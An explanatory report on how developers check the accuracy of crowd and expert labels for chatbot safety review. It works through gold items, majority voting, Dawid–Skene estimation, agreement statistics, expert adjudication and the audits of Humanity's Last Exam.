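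The mix of gold items matters as much as the number. If eight of the ten are safe answers, a person who marks everything safe will always pass. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, compared workers' accuracy on the two categories in seven sets of yes-or-no labels. A worker's typical gap between the two categories ranged from about 6 percentage points when judging the mood of film reviews to 41 points when spotting a certain kind of bird. A single accuracy score would hide such a gap, so a safety team should count missed harms and false alarms separately.

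The known answers can be wrong. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) warn in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that gold standards are often biased and "almost always noisy". If one of the ten gold items has a wrong recorded answer, the 90%-accurate reviewer's chance of passing falls from 93% to 79%. If the writer of the toothache item had forgotten to add up the tablets, reviewers who did add them up would lose a mark.

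Workers may also come to recognise gold items. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite earlier research which found that Mechanical Turk workers talked to one another about tasks, so a developer should replace its gold items regularly.

### Majority voting

Gold items cover only the questions whose answers the developer already knows. For other questions, the developer can ask several people and take the most common label. Amazon Web Services' *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* told customers to choose the number of workers per item based on how difficult the job was, and warned that extra workers might make no difference to simple jobs. Amazon's tool for building datasets combined the labels automatically, but customers using its tool for human review of model outputs had to combine them themselves.

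The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Suppose five reviewers judge an answer independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right. The chance that three particular reviewers are right and the other two wrong is p³(1 − p)², and there are ten ways to choose the three. There are five ways to choose four reviewers and one way to choose all five, so:

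P(majority is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each reviewer is right 75% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five out of five are right are 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 25 such reviewers, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But if each reviewer is right only 45% of the time, a majority of five is right about 41% of the time and a majority of 25 about 31%. On a yes-or-no question that misleads most people, the developer would therefore get the right answer more often by asking one person than by taking the majority of 25.

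Giving every reviewer an equal vote can also make the combined label less accurate than the best reviewer's own. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only about 82% of the time, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the strong one. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) addresses this by ranking workers on gold items and giving better workers more weight. It found that a few top-ranked workers could match or beat a larger group.

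However, simple voting is often good enough. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out how much labelling error a majority vote can tolerate, for a given mix of categories, and still be as accurate as the best possible method of combining the labels. Within those limits, a more elaborate method would not improve accuracy.

### When reviewers share a mistake

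The calculation for five reviewers assumes that they make mistakes independently. This assumption fails for the toothache answer. The answer sounds reasonable, and reviewers see the danger only if they add six tablets to four, so if one reviewer misses it, others probably will too.

Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the answers, but only 15% of the time on the fifth that require arithmetic. Their average accuracy is 75%. A majority vote of five reviewers is right on more than 99% of the ordinary answers but less than 3% of those that require arithmetic. Overall, the majority is right 80% of the time, whereas it would be right 90% of the time if the reviewers had the same average accuracy but made independent errors. Increasing the number of reviewers to a thousand would leave the figure at 80%, because nearly all the remaining errors are on questions that mislead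 most people.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth, judged by how much the share of correct votes varies. If r is the correlation between any two reviewers' results, then:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.1 between reviewers, a thousand reviewers give about as much information as ten independent ones. In the example with the sums, the correlation is 0.48, so a crowd of any size gives no more information than about two independent reviewers.

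*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a group of language models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably explains part of the shortfall.

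People make shared mistakes too. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that most respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they all relied on knowing it as a large, historic city in the state. In another of their studies, art professionals judged whether works would sell for more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time.

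Prelec and colleagues suggest also asking each person how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Reviewers who overlooked the sum would expect nearly everyone to mark the toothache answer safe, while those who did the sum would expect to be outnumbered. If reviewers predict on average that 10% will mark it unsafe and 30% do, the method selects "unsafe". Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was only 14% on the general-knowledge questions, the one set that used Mechanical Turk workers. The method needs a second question for every item and at least some reviewers who notice the problem.

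### The Dawid–Skene method

A developer could discount careless reviewers if it knew how often each one erred, but some may have answered too few gold items to show this. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates from the labels alone. They were working on medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things, and nobody knows the true answer.

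Their method gives each reviewer an error table, which shows how often that person applies each label to items of each true category. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with three reviewers and two categories. With "unsafe" and "safe" as the categories, their figures are:

| Reviewer | Share of unsafe answers marked unsafe | Share of safe answers marked unsafe | Label for this answer |
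|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Safe |

A majority vote would label this answer unsafe. Suppose, though, that only 20% of answers are unsafe. The chance that an answer is unsafe and gets these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The chance that it is safe and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The first figure is about 11% of their sum, so the answer is probably safe. The first two reviewers flag so many safe answers that their flags are weak evidence. A safety team might still have someone check the answer, since an 11% chance of dangerous advice is not small.

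In practice nobody knows the error tables at the start, so the method estimates the tables and the true labels in turn:

1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being unsafe, such as the share of its reviewers who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and work out each reviewer's error table and the overall share of unsafe answers. If 20 answers are provisionally unsafe and a reviewer flagged 15 of them, the first entry in that reviewer's table is 75%.
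3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability for every answer, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

This loop is an example of expectation–maximisation, the "EM" in Dawid and Skene's title. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) explains that it finds estimates that fit the labels better than any similar estimates, but that a very different set might fit better still. The starting point can therefore affect the result.

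The method handles some kinds of bad work well. If a reviewer marks 90% of answers unsafe whatever they contain, both entries in the table are 90% and the labels cancel out of the calculation. Labels from a reviewer who is consistently too strict are still useful, because the table corrects for the strictness.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on labels from 228 Mechanical Turk workers, who chose which meaning a word had in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels for each sentence and paid about 33 cents per final label, compared with 70 cents in an earlier project with trained students. For 42 of the 45 words, the method gave at least 80% of its final labels a probability above 99%. These probabilities depend on the assumption that workers err independently, so they would be too high if many workers misunderstood the same meaning.

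Dawid–Skene can fail to correct an error that most reviewers share. Suppose five people review 1,000 answers, of which 100 are plainly unsafe, 100 give an overdose that reviewers can catch only by doing a sum, and 800 are safe. Three of the reviewers never do sums, two always do, and they make no other mistakes. If the loop starts from the majority vote, it treats all the overdose answers as safe. The three who skip the sums then get perfect error tables, while the two careful reviewers appear to have wrongly flagged 100 of 900 safe answers, a false-alarm rate of 11%. The second round changes nothing, so the method stops with every overdose answer labelled safe and the three reviewers who missed them rated as the most reliable.

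Gold items can prevent this. If they include both plain dangers and overdoses, they show that the three reviewers miss some unsafe answers and that the two careful ones raise no false alarms. When the loop starts from tables based on these results, it labels all 1,000 answers correctly. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way to set the starting values before combining the labels of two language models. But a developer that has never thought of the sum will not write a gold item about it.

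Researchers have also modified the Dawid–Skene method, which treats all unsafe answers as equally easy to recognise. Han and colleagues let items differ in difficulty. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, allowed for workers who make the same mistakes, and their method had the highest average accuracy of the ten they compared on 17 datasets. But Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a study in which many advanced methods did no better than a majority vote when each item had about five labels or more. A developer with that many labels per item should probably spend money on improving its gold items rather than on a more advanced method.

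### Removing bad workers

A developer also has to decide which workers to stop hiring. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, hired 107 Mechanical Turk workers to talk to chatbots about maths problems or documents they were writing, and then rate the chatbots. They admitted only Amazon's "Masters" with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. They released the work in batches. After each one, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checked for poor submissions, and the first author read the rest for any it had missed. The researchers removed the poor submissions and barred the workers responsible, about 6% of the total.

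The 6% is far below the 31% who failed Zhang and colleagues' attention check. The "Masters" requirement and the pay of about $20 an hour may have helped. The two studies also used different tasks and definitions of bad work, so the gap does not measure the effect of the requirement or the pay. The 6% includes only workers whom GPT-4o or the author caught.

Developers can also look for workers who often disagree with the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter did this during their project, and warned or blocked people whose labels looked very poor. They blocked five of 228 workers and later readmitted one. In the toothache case, this rule would count against the only reviewer who did the sum. Someone should read a sample of the disputed labels before blocking anyone, especially because Amazon investigated workers who were blocked often and could suspend them from the marketplace.

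### Measuring agreement

Developers often judge a set of labels by how far the reviewers agree, which they can calculate without knowing any true answers. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 chatbot answers:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 20 | 30 |
| First reviewer does not flag | 30 | 920 |

Two reviewers gave the same label to 940 of 1,000 answers, so their raw agreement is 94%. Most of that agreement comes from the 920 answers that neither flagged. Each reviewer flagged 50 answers, or 5%. If each had flagged 5% at random, both would have flagged 0.25% of the answers and both would have left 90.25% unflagged, so they would have agreed on 90.5%.

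Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa reflects agreement on flags better than the 94% raw agreement does, since both reviewers flagged only 20 of the 80 answers that either flagged.

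Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). When 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes", kappa was 0.18. In a rearranged version of the data, with 27 agreements on "yes" and 26 on "no", kappa was 0.77, although raw agreement was still 88%.

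Comparing kappas from different projects is therefore risky. Two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0.64 on a batch that is half unsafe, but only 0.25 on a batch that is 5% unsafe. The low figure is still a useful warning, because about two thirds of each reviewer's flags in the second batch would be false alarms. Developers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing all four counts along with kappa.

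Kappa in this form compares two people who label the same items. Crowd projects usually have many reviewers who each see only part of the work, and for these, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the reviewers disagree on 6% of the answers. Two labels drawn at random from their combined labels would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.37. Kappa and alpha give different values when one reviewer flags much more than the other, because kappa uses each reviewer's own flagging rate and alpha pools their labels. Alpha can also treat a 4 and a 5 on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a 0 and a 5.

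When reviewers give scores, their agreement may instead be reported as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. Suppose one reviewer gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the answers in the same order, but the second always scores them one point higher. The "consistency" form of ICC ignores that difference and gives 1, while the "absolute agreement" form counts it and gives 0.77. The difference matters if the developer blocks every answer that scores below 3, because the first reviewer would block two answers and the second only one. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise calculating both forms, together with the older one-way form. If the consistency figure is higher than the absolute agreement figure, some reviewers are systematically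 harsher than others.

In a guideline summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one above 0.9 excellent. They also ask researchers to state which form of ICC they used and whether the figure describes one rating or an average of several. The terms "poor" and "excellent" mean little when nearly every answer gets the same score, as may happen with a well-behaved chatbot. *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* had this problem with ratings of medical images and reported raw agreement as its main measure. Raw agreement would be a poor substitute for the ICC in safety labelling, since two reviewers who never flagged anything would agree completely.

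### Why agreement is not accuracy

High agreement shows that reviewers are applying the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. If every reviewer forgets to add up the tablets, they will all agree that the toothache answer is safe. Low agreement can result from carelessness, but also from other causes, such as differences in values. In SimulatorArena, 78.5% of pairs of people who discussed the same writing topic with the same chatbot rated the interaction differently, but each person had a separate conversation, so both ratings could be fair.

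Zhang and colleagues' screening raised agreement sharply. Eight of the 12 workers they kept completed a new job, scoring how far pairs of summaries contained the same information. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 other workers who had met the same entry conditions but had not taken the test. Leaving out the unscreened workers who had rushed or done very few tasks made almost no difference. A statistical filter that kept the fifth of the unscreened workers who seemed most reliable raised alpha to 0.380. A stricter setting raised it to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no labels.

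The researchers then compared the screened workers' scores with expert judgements on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have matched the experts fairly well or not at all. The experts' alpha, a measure of their agreement with one another, was only 0.52, so their judgements were an uncertain standard. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their screening reliably found workers who agreed with one another, and that developers who also want correct labels may need to test for correctness separately.

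## How is expert work checked?

A developer that sends the toothache exchange to pharmacists instead of a crowd still has to check whether their labels are right. The methods for checking a crowd's work help less here, largely because experts' time is expensive. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes over the exchange and the labelling service charges $67 an hour, one reading costs about $11 and five cost about $56. For 1,000 exchanges, that is about $11,000 or $56,000. A developer that can afford only two readings of each exchange cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote.

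Gold items are a problem too, because only another expert can write the answer to a hard question. They also take up working time. *FINCH* (2025), a test of how well AI agents handle finance and accounting, took more than 700 hours of expert work for 172 assignments, or about four hours each. At that pace, a ten-item gold test would take one person a full working week. The Dawid–Skene method needs many labels from each person to estimate error rates, and an expert on such a project may produce only a few dozen.

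The checker also has to know as much as the person whose work they check. A project manager can see that a pharmacist left a criterion blank, but may not notice that the chatbot should have asked about the man's liver. Projects that use experts therefore put more effort into choosing them and have other experts read their work. The detailed examples below come from projects on finance, auditing, law and personal data, which faced the same problem as a safety team.

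### Choosing the experts

Many licensing bodies publish registers in which anyone can look up a pharmacist or an accountant. A labelling service can compare the register entry with an identity document and a live video call. This catches invented and lapsed qualifications. However, a licensed pharmacist could pass the check and then hand the account to someone else.

A professional licence does not guarantee careful work. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) built *FinancialAuditBench*, a test of AI agents on audit work, with the help of certified public accountants, who hold the US licence for auditing. A senior auditor still had to correct errors in the proposed answers.

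The expert's specialty has to fit the question. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe an expert labelling procedure based on their work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and news databases. They warn that an experienced cardiologist may not be competent in oncology, and that law and finance have similar divisions. Because suitable experts are scarce, they advise planning for the shortage before fixing the size of a project. Matching experts to questions prevents confident mistakes by people from a neighbouring field, but not mistakes common throughout a specialty.

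Projects also use the word "expert" loosely. *FINCH* describes all five members of its team as experts, but only two had a background in finance as well as computer science. The other three were computer scientists and were probably good at finding broken formulas, but less able to question how a company had valued an asset.

A paid trial task tests whether a person can turn knowledge into usable labels. The service gives the candidate a few old items whose answers senior experts have already settled, and pays for the time so that busy professionals will take part. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable entry test at Centific, a data company. Candidates had to score at least 85% to join a project marking personal details, such as passport and bank account numbers, in texts from 13 combinations of language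 and country. Many of the annotators were specialists in languages or language models and received further training, so the project falls somewhere between crowd and expert work.

A trial catches people who ignore the instructions or cannot explain their grades. Like a small set of gold items, a short trial measures accuracy poorly. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time will get all three items right in 42% of three-item trials. A senior expert can learn more by reading the candidate's reasons than by counting correct answers. However, people may take more care over a trial than over their two-hundredth item.

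### Agreeing on the rules

Well-qualified experts may still disagree because the instructions are unclear. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of instructions for human evaluators from leading language-technology conferences and journals. It found that 77% of the instructions had at least one of eight recurring weaknesses, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing edge cases. The team recommends having a language model draft the instructions, revising them by hand and then asking a model to look for remaining weaknesses. They also want people to check for ethical oversights and unconscious bias, because they do not trust a model to find these alone.

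The next step is calibration, in which all the experts independently label the same small batch, then compare their answers and discuss the differences. The project lead then rewrites any unclear instructions. Chen and colleagues advise filling the batch with varied and difficult cases. For the toothache project, one such case might be an answer that gives the correct daily limit but never asks about liver disease. If two pharmacists mark it safe and a third marks it unsafe, the policy needs a rule on whether the chatbot must ask.

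Chen and colleagues say that skipping calibration is the most common cause of low agreement, but they base this on experience and give no figures. Calibration reveals where experts read a rule differently, but not mistakes that they all make. The three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied still disagreed after a calibration session.

### Second readings

After calibration, a second expert can either review the first expert's work or label the item from scratch.

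The *FINCH* team had one person prepare each assignment and usually two others review it. One team member worked only as a reviewer and read every assignment. Two AI models also flagged possible problems, which people then verified. About 40% of the assignments went through at least one revision, and more than 20 assignments went through three or more rounds of checking.

Reviewers wanted changes to about 69 of the 172 assignments, or 40%. Some of the changes may have been minor, so this is not an error rate, but a project that published its experts' first drafts would have kept all these faults. But a reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it without redoing the work, and any misconception held by the full-time reviewer could have affected the whole collection.

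At least two Centific annotators labelled each text independently, and the company accepted the result if their raw agreement met a threshold, which varied by language and country but was at least 85%. Texts that fell short went to arbitration, Centific's name for adjudication. An experienced reviewer chose the better of the two versions, corrected it if necessary and recorded the type of error, such as a missed detail or a wrong category.

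Reviewers checked a smaller share of the work as the project grew. They looked at all the flagged texts in the pilot and at 50–80% of the disagreements in the training phase. In full production they checked only 10–15% of the data, because of time and cost. Meena and colleagues report that some annotators marked texts as free of personal details when the texts clearly contained some. If both annotators of a text made this mistake, they would agree and the text would not go to arbitration.

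Suppose two pharmacists each miss ten of the same 100 dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about one. But if half of each pharmacist's misses come from the same gap in their training, they will both miss about five, and rereading only the disputed items will never find those five.

### Settling disagreements

Under Chen and colleagues' procedure, the two experts first try to resolve their disputed items together. If they cannot, a neutral expert decides, so the result does not depend on "whoever argues longer". The project lead should choose this person in advance. The team uses the reconciled labels as the standard, rather than a majority vote or one expert's opinion, and uses the disputes to improve the instructions and the criteria given to LLM judges.

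Adjudication works well when one of two experts has made a slip. For example, a pharmacist who missed a calculation should quickly agree after seeing a colleague's. But the adjudicator can also be wrong, and there may be no further check. Disputes over values, such as whether a chatbot should discuss doses at all, should go back to the developer.

For *FinancialAuditBench*, a senior auditor with more than ten years' experience settled disagreements, and senior auditors reviewed all the final work. The project took more than 1,100 hours of auditors' time and produced 90 tasks. Huang and colleagues report no agreement score because the auditors developed much of their feedback together, over several rounds of revision.

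Leaving out the agreement score was reasonable. Kappa and similar measures assume that people labelled the items independently, so a score calculated after a discussion would mostly show that the discussion had ended in agreement. But without a score, readers cannot tell how often another senior auditor would have reached a different answer. The team could have asked two auditors from outside the project to complete ten of its audit documents separately to get at least a rough estimate.

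The auditors' method of checking rubrics would suit safety work. A senior auditor wrote examples, an AI model extended them to the other tasks, and licensed accountants tested the resulting rubrics on several models' answers and revised them. If a dangerous answer about a toothache got full marks in such a test, the writer would know that the rubric had a gap.

These procedures work better with a stable group of experts. Chen and colleagues found that their core team contributed more as the project went on, pointing out flaws in plans for collecting data and proposing new tasks.

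### Sampling by an outside expert

An outside expert can find errors that everyone on the project shares. The expert labels a random sample of finished items without seeing the project's labels, then compares the two sets of labels. The sample must include items on which the project's experts agreed.

If 5% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 40%. A small sample therefore usually reveals a common fault but may miss a rare one, even if the rare one is more dangerous. A safety team could take extra samples from high-risk subjects such as overdoses. Even then, an outside reviewer with the same training as the project's experts may miss some of the same errors.

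### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows that a project can recruit highly qualified people and still publish many doubtful answers. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released this test of AI models in 2025. Its 2,500 public questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The test covers academic knowledge, but its answer key is a set of expert labels, and the checks on those labels could fail in the same way in a safety review.

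*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how its questions were checked. A question went to human review only if several leading AI models failed to answer it correctly, which happened in about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and organisers and reviewers approved the final selection. However, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found that the instructions excused reviewers from verifying the author's whole solution if this would take more than five minutes. A question could therefore pass every stage without anyone except its author having solved it.

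The requirement that questions defeat AI models probably increased the share with wrong official answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain as well, because the models will rarely match a wrong official answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. The same can happen in a safety review if a developer keeps only the cases where a model disagrees with the human label, because these will include many of the reviewers' mistakes.

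In July 2025 FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own search agent, Crow, and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse itself estimated the contradicted share at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

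One disputed question was how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials. On their reading, staff must use an ampule immediately, but a chatbot that gave this more cautious answer would have been marked wrong.

Before releasing the exam, its makers ran two audits of 200 questions each, in which students from leading US universities solved the questions in full. Organisers, auditors and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After removing or revising faulty questions, the makers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In response to FutureHouse's audit, they also commissioned a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed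 with about 18% of those, or 25% if a single expert's objection counted.

The makers argue that a single reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that supports an answer. They also say that some answers came from contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option. Their figures give the first argument some support, since more than a quarter of the questions to which at least one expert objected did not count as disputed once the makers considered the other experts' views. But 18% of answers still counted as disputed. The question writers also had a reason to defend their questions in the earlier audits, since an accepted question could bring co-authorship and a prize of up to $5,000. And if an answer rests on an unpublished experiment, other experts may have no way to check it.

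The exam lacked a second expert to answer every question without seeing the official answer. At an hour per question and $67 an hour, this would have cost about $168,000, a third of the $500,000 prize fund. Many questions would have taken longer, but the makers could have started with subjects such as medicine, where a wrong answer can do more harm.

After the release, HLE's makers paid for reports of errors and announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models tried to solve it, and Alibaba's own experts made the decision. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged and found repairable faults in another 1,143. For each of these, two expert teams independently proposed changes, and a further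 expert chose or combined them. Not all 1,143 had wrong answers, because the faults also included missing conditions and poor notation.

Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam. They gained 30 to 40 points where the original question or answer had been wrong. These gains suggest that many of the repairs were right, but they are not independent proof, because Zhai and colleagues had used AI models' answers to help decide what to repair.

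The remaining 689 questions were still uncertain. The team published each with the reason for the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. A safety team could treat its hardest cases the same way, instead of confidently labelling them "safe" when its own experts dispute that label.

The table compares the controls for crowd and expert reviewers, and lists errors that can still get past the expert controls.

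| Purpose | Crowd control | Expert control | Errors that experts may still make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm who is working | Document, phone and device checks | Identity check against a licence register | A licensed person lends out the account |
| Find suitable people | Approval rate and a short qualification test | Match to a specialty, then a paid trial task | Care declines after the trial |
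| Apply the rules consistently | Training examples | Calibration on difficult shared cases | Everyone misreads a rule in the same way |
| Catch individual mistakes | Hidden gold items and repeated labels | A second expert's reading | Both experts miss the same danger |
| Settle disagreements | Majority vote or Dawid–Skene | Discussion, then adjudication by a neutral expert | The adjudicator is wrong |
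| Test the finished labels | Comparison with a sample of expert labels | Random sampling by an outside expert | A rare error falls outside the sample, or the whole profession shares it |

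## Do experts judge more accurately than a crowd?

Experts do better in most direct comparisons, but the size of the gap depends on the task. Crowd workers have labelled short passages of privacy policies almost as accurately as law students. In another study, crowd workers rated correct answers only slightly higher than answers with several major errors. An expert label can cost nine times as much as a crowd label, so a developer needs to know how large the gap is likely to be for its task. Comparing the studies takes some care because researchers have used the word "expert" for communication professors, doctoral students and people with a master's degree in any subject.

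### A case for the crowd

In *Calpric*, Qiu, Lie and Austin (2023) needed thousands of labelled passages to train software to read the privacy policies of Android apps, which tell users what personal data an app collects, shares and stores. Law students had labelled an earlier collection, OPP-115, but they took an average of 72 minutes per policy because they had to find the relevant passages as well as label them.

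Calpric's software picked out sentences about one kind of data, such as location or health, and added neighbouring sentences on the same topic. Workers saw only this passage and answered multiple-choice questions about it. For example, they chose whether the policy said that the app shared location data, said that it did not, gave the user a choice or did not mention it.

In a trial with three policies, 55% of workers' labels were correct when they had to search the whole document, 63% when they saw one paragraph at a time and 78% when they saw Calpric's passages. The passages also cut the time per label from about four and a half minutes to one. Some workers who searched whole documents stopped reading at "We do not track your location" and missed the exception for users who had opted in.

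Qiu and colleagues then gave 600 sets of questions to ten Mechanical Turk workers and ten law students. They accepted a label only if at least eight of the ten people in a group agreed on it.

| | Mechanical Turk workers | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels accepted | 81% | 83% |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 98% | 99% |
| Cost per accepted label | $0.92 | $8.20 |

The accuracy figures exclude labels on which a group failed to agree. If those count as failures, the crowd produced a correct label about 79% of the time and the law students about 82%. The groups are still close, but a developer that needs a label for every item should expect accuracy nearer to 79% than to 98%.

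Calpric sent 100 disputed passages back for up to ten more labels each, and only three reached the required agreement. Many of the passages were long or ambiguous. Calpric could discard them because it had more than three million others to choose from. A safety team has less freedom to discard disputed exchanges, since they may be the ones that most need a decision.

The answer key also slightly favours the law students. It came from OPP-115, which other law students had annotated, so a misreading common among law students would have counted as correct. Law students are also not lawyers, so the comparison shows that a screened crowd can read a short passage about as well as people with some legal training, but not that it can replace legal advice.

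Workers answered questions about what a policy said, not about whether the app obeyed the law. Qiu and colleagues argue that an ordinary person's reading matters here, because users can give valid consent only to terms they can understand. But they admit that "sharing" has a special meaning in California's privacy law, which workers may not know. A crowd could therefore label a passage as an ordinary reader would understand it and still get its legal effect wrong.

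These workers were also a selected group. They had at least 500 approved tasks, used Android phones and had passed a test on the kind of data they would label. The agreement rate rose with pay up to a point, from 32% for workers who earned less than $1 an hour to 76% at $5.20 and 77% at $13.

### Judging emotional support

Crowd workers did much worse on a task that depended less on plain reading. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions for reviewers. There were 21 questions in all, such as whether the helper gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's feelings.

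Three experts, two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, supplied 3,150 ratings. The researchers compared these with 2,844 crowd ratings. For three of the four collections, they reused ratings from earlier studies.

The measure of agreement was a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a two-point gap between ratings counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58, so the experts typically achieved a little more than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed most on whether the helper asked about the person's experiences, where one pair reached 0.84.

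The median kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.33. The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the results for the individual questions support 0.33. Even after training, workers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. On whether the helper asked about the person's experiences, workers with up to an hour's training had a kappa of 0.51 with the experts, while the lowest kappa among the experts was 0.74.

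Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between how well the experts agreed with one another on a question and how well the crowd agreed with the experts on it. With just 21 questions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6. Still, a developer should not assume that a question is safe to give to a crowd because experts answer it consistently. On practical advice, for example, the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, while the crowd's kappa with them was 0.34.

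The crowd did match the experts on one question, whether the reply expressed warmth or concern. Its kappa with the experts was 0.70, higher than the kappa between any two experts. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the researchers used the median of the three expert ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's. But most people do learn to recognise warmth without professional training.

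Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the helper answered a complaint by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought the remark validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay reviewers give credit for good intentions. If so, a chatbot that politely dismisses a distressed user's problem may get higher ratings from a crowd than it deserves.

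Whether the experts' ratings were more accurate depends on what the developer wants to measure. In one collection, the people who had described their problems also reported how the replies made them feel. On six questions, the crowd's ratings matched these reports better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers warn that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have inflated their ratings to be kind. Even so, a developer has good reason to ask ordinary people how a reply feels to ordinary users, though it should ask specialists whether the reply follows good practice.

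### What crowd workers look at

Experiments with older models suggest that many crowd workers pay more attention to how a text is written than to what it says. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 Mechanical Turk workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, from 2019, and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, from 2020, compared with 50% for random guessing.

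The researchers classified the reasons in 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 test. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only 25% concerned content. Most of the rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker thought a machine would not understand a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story.

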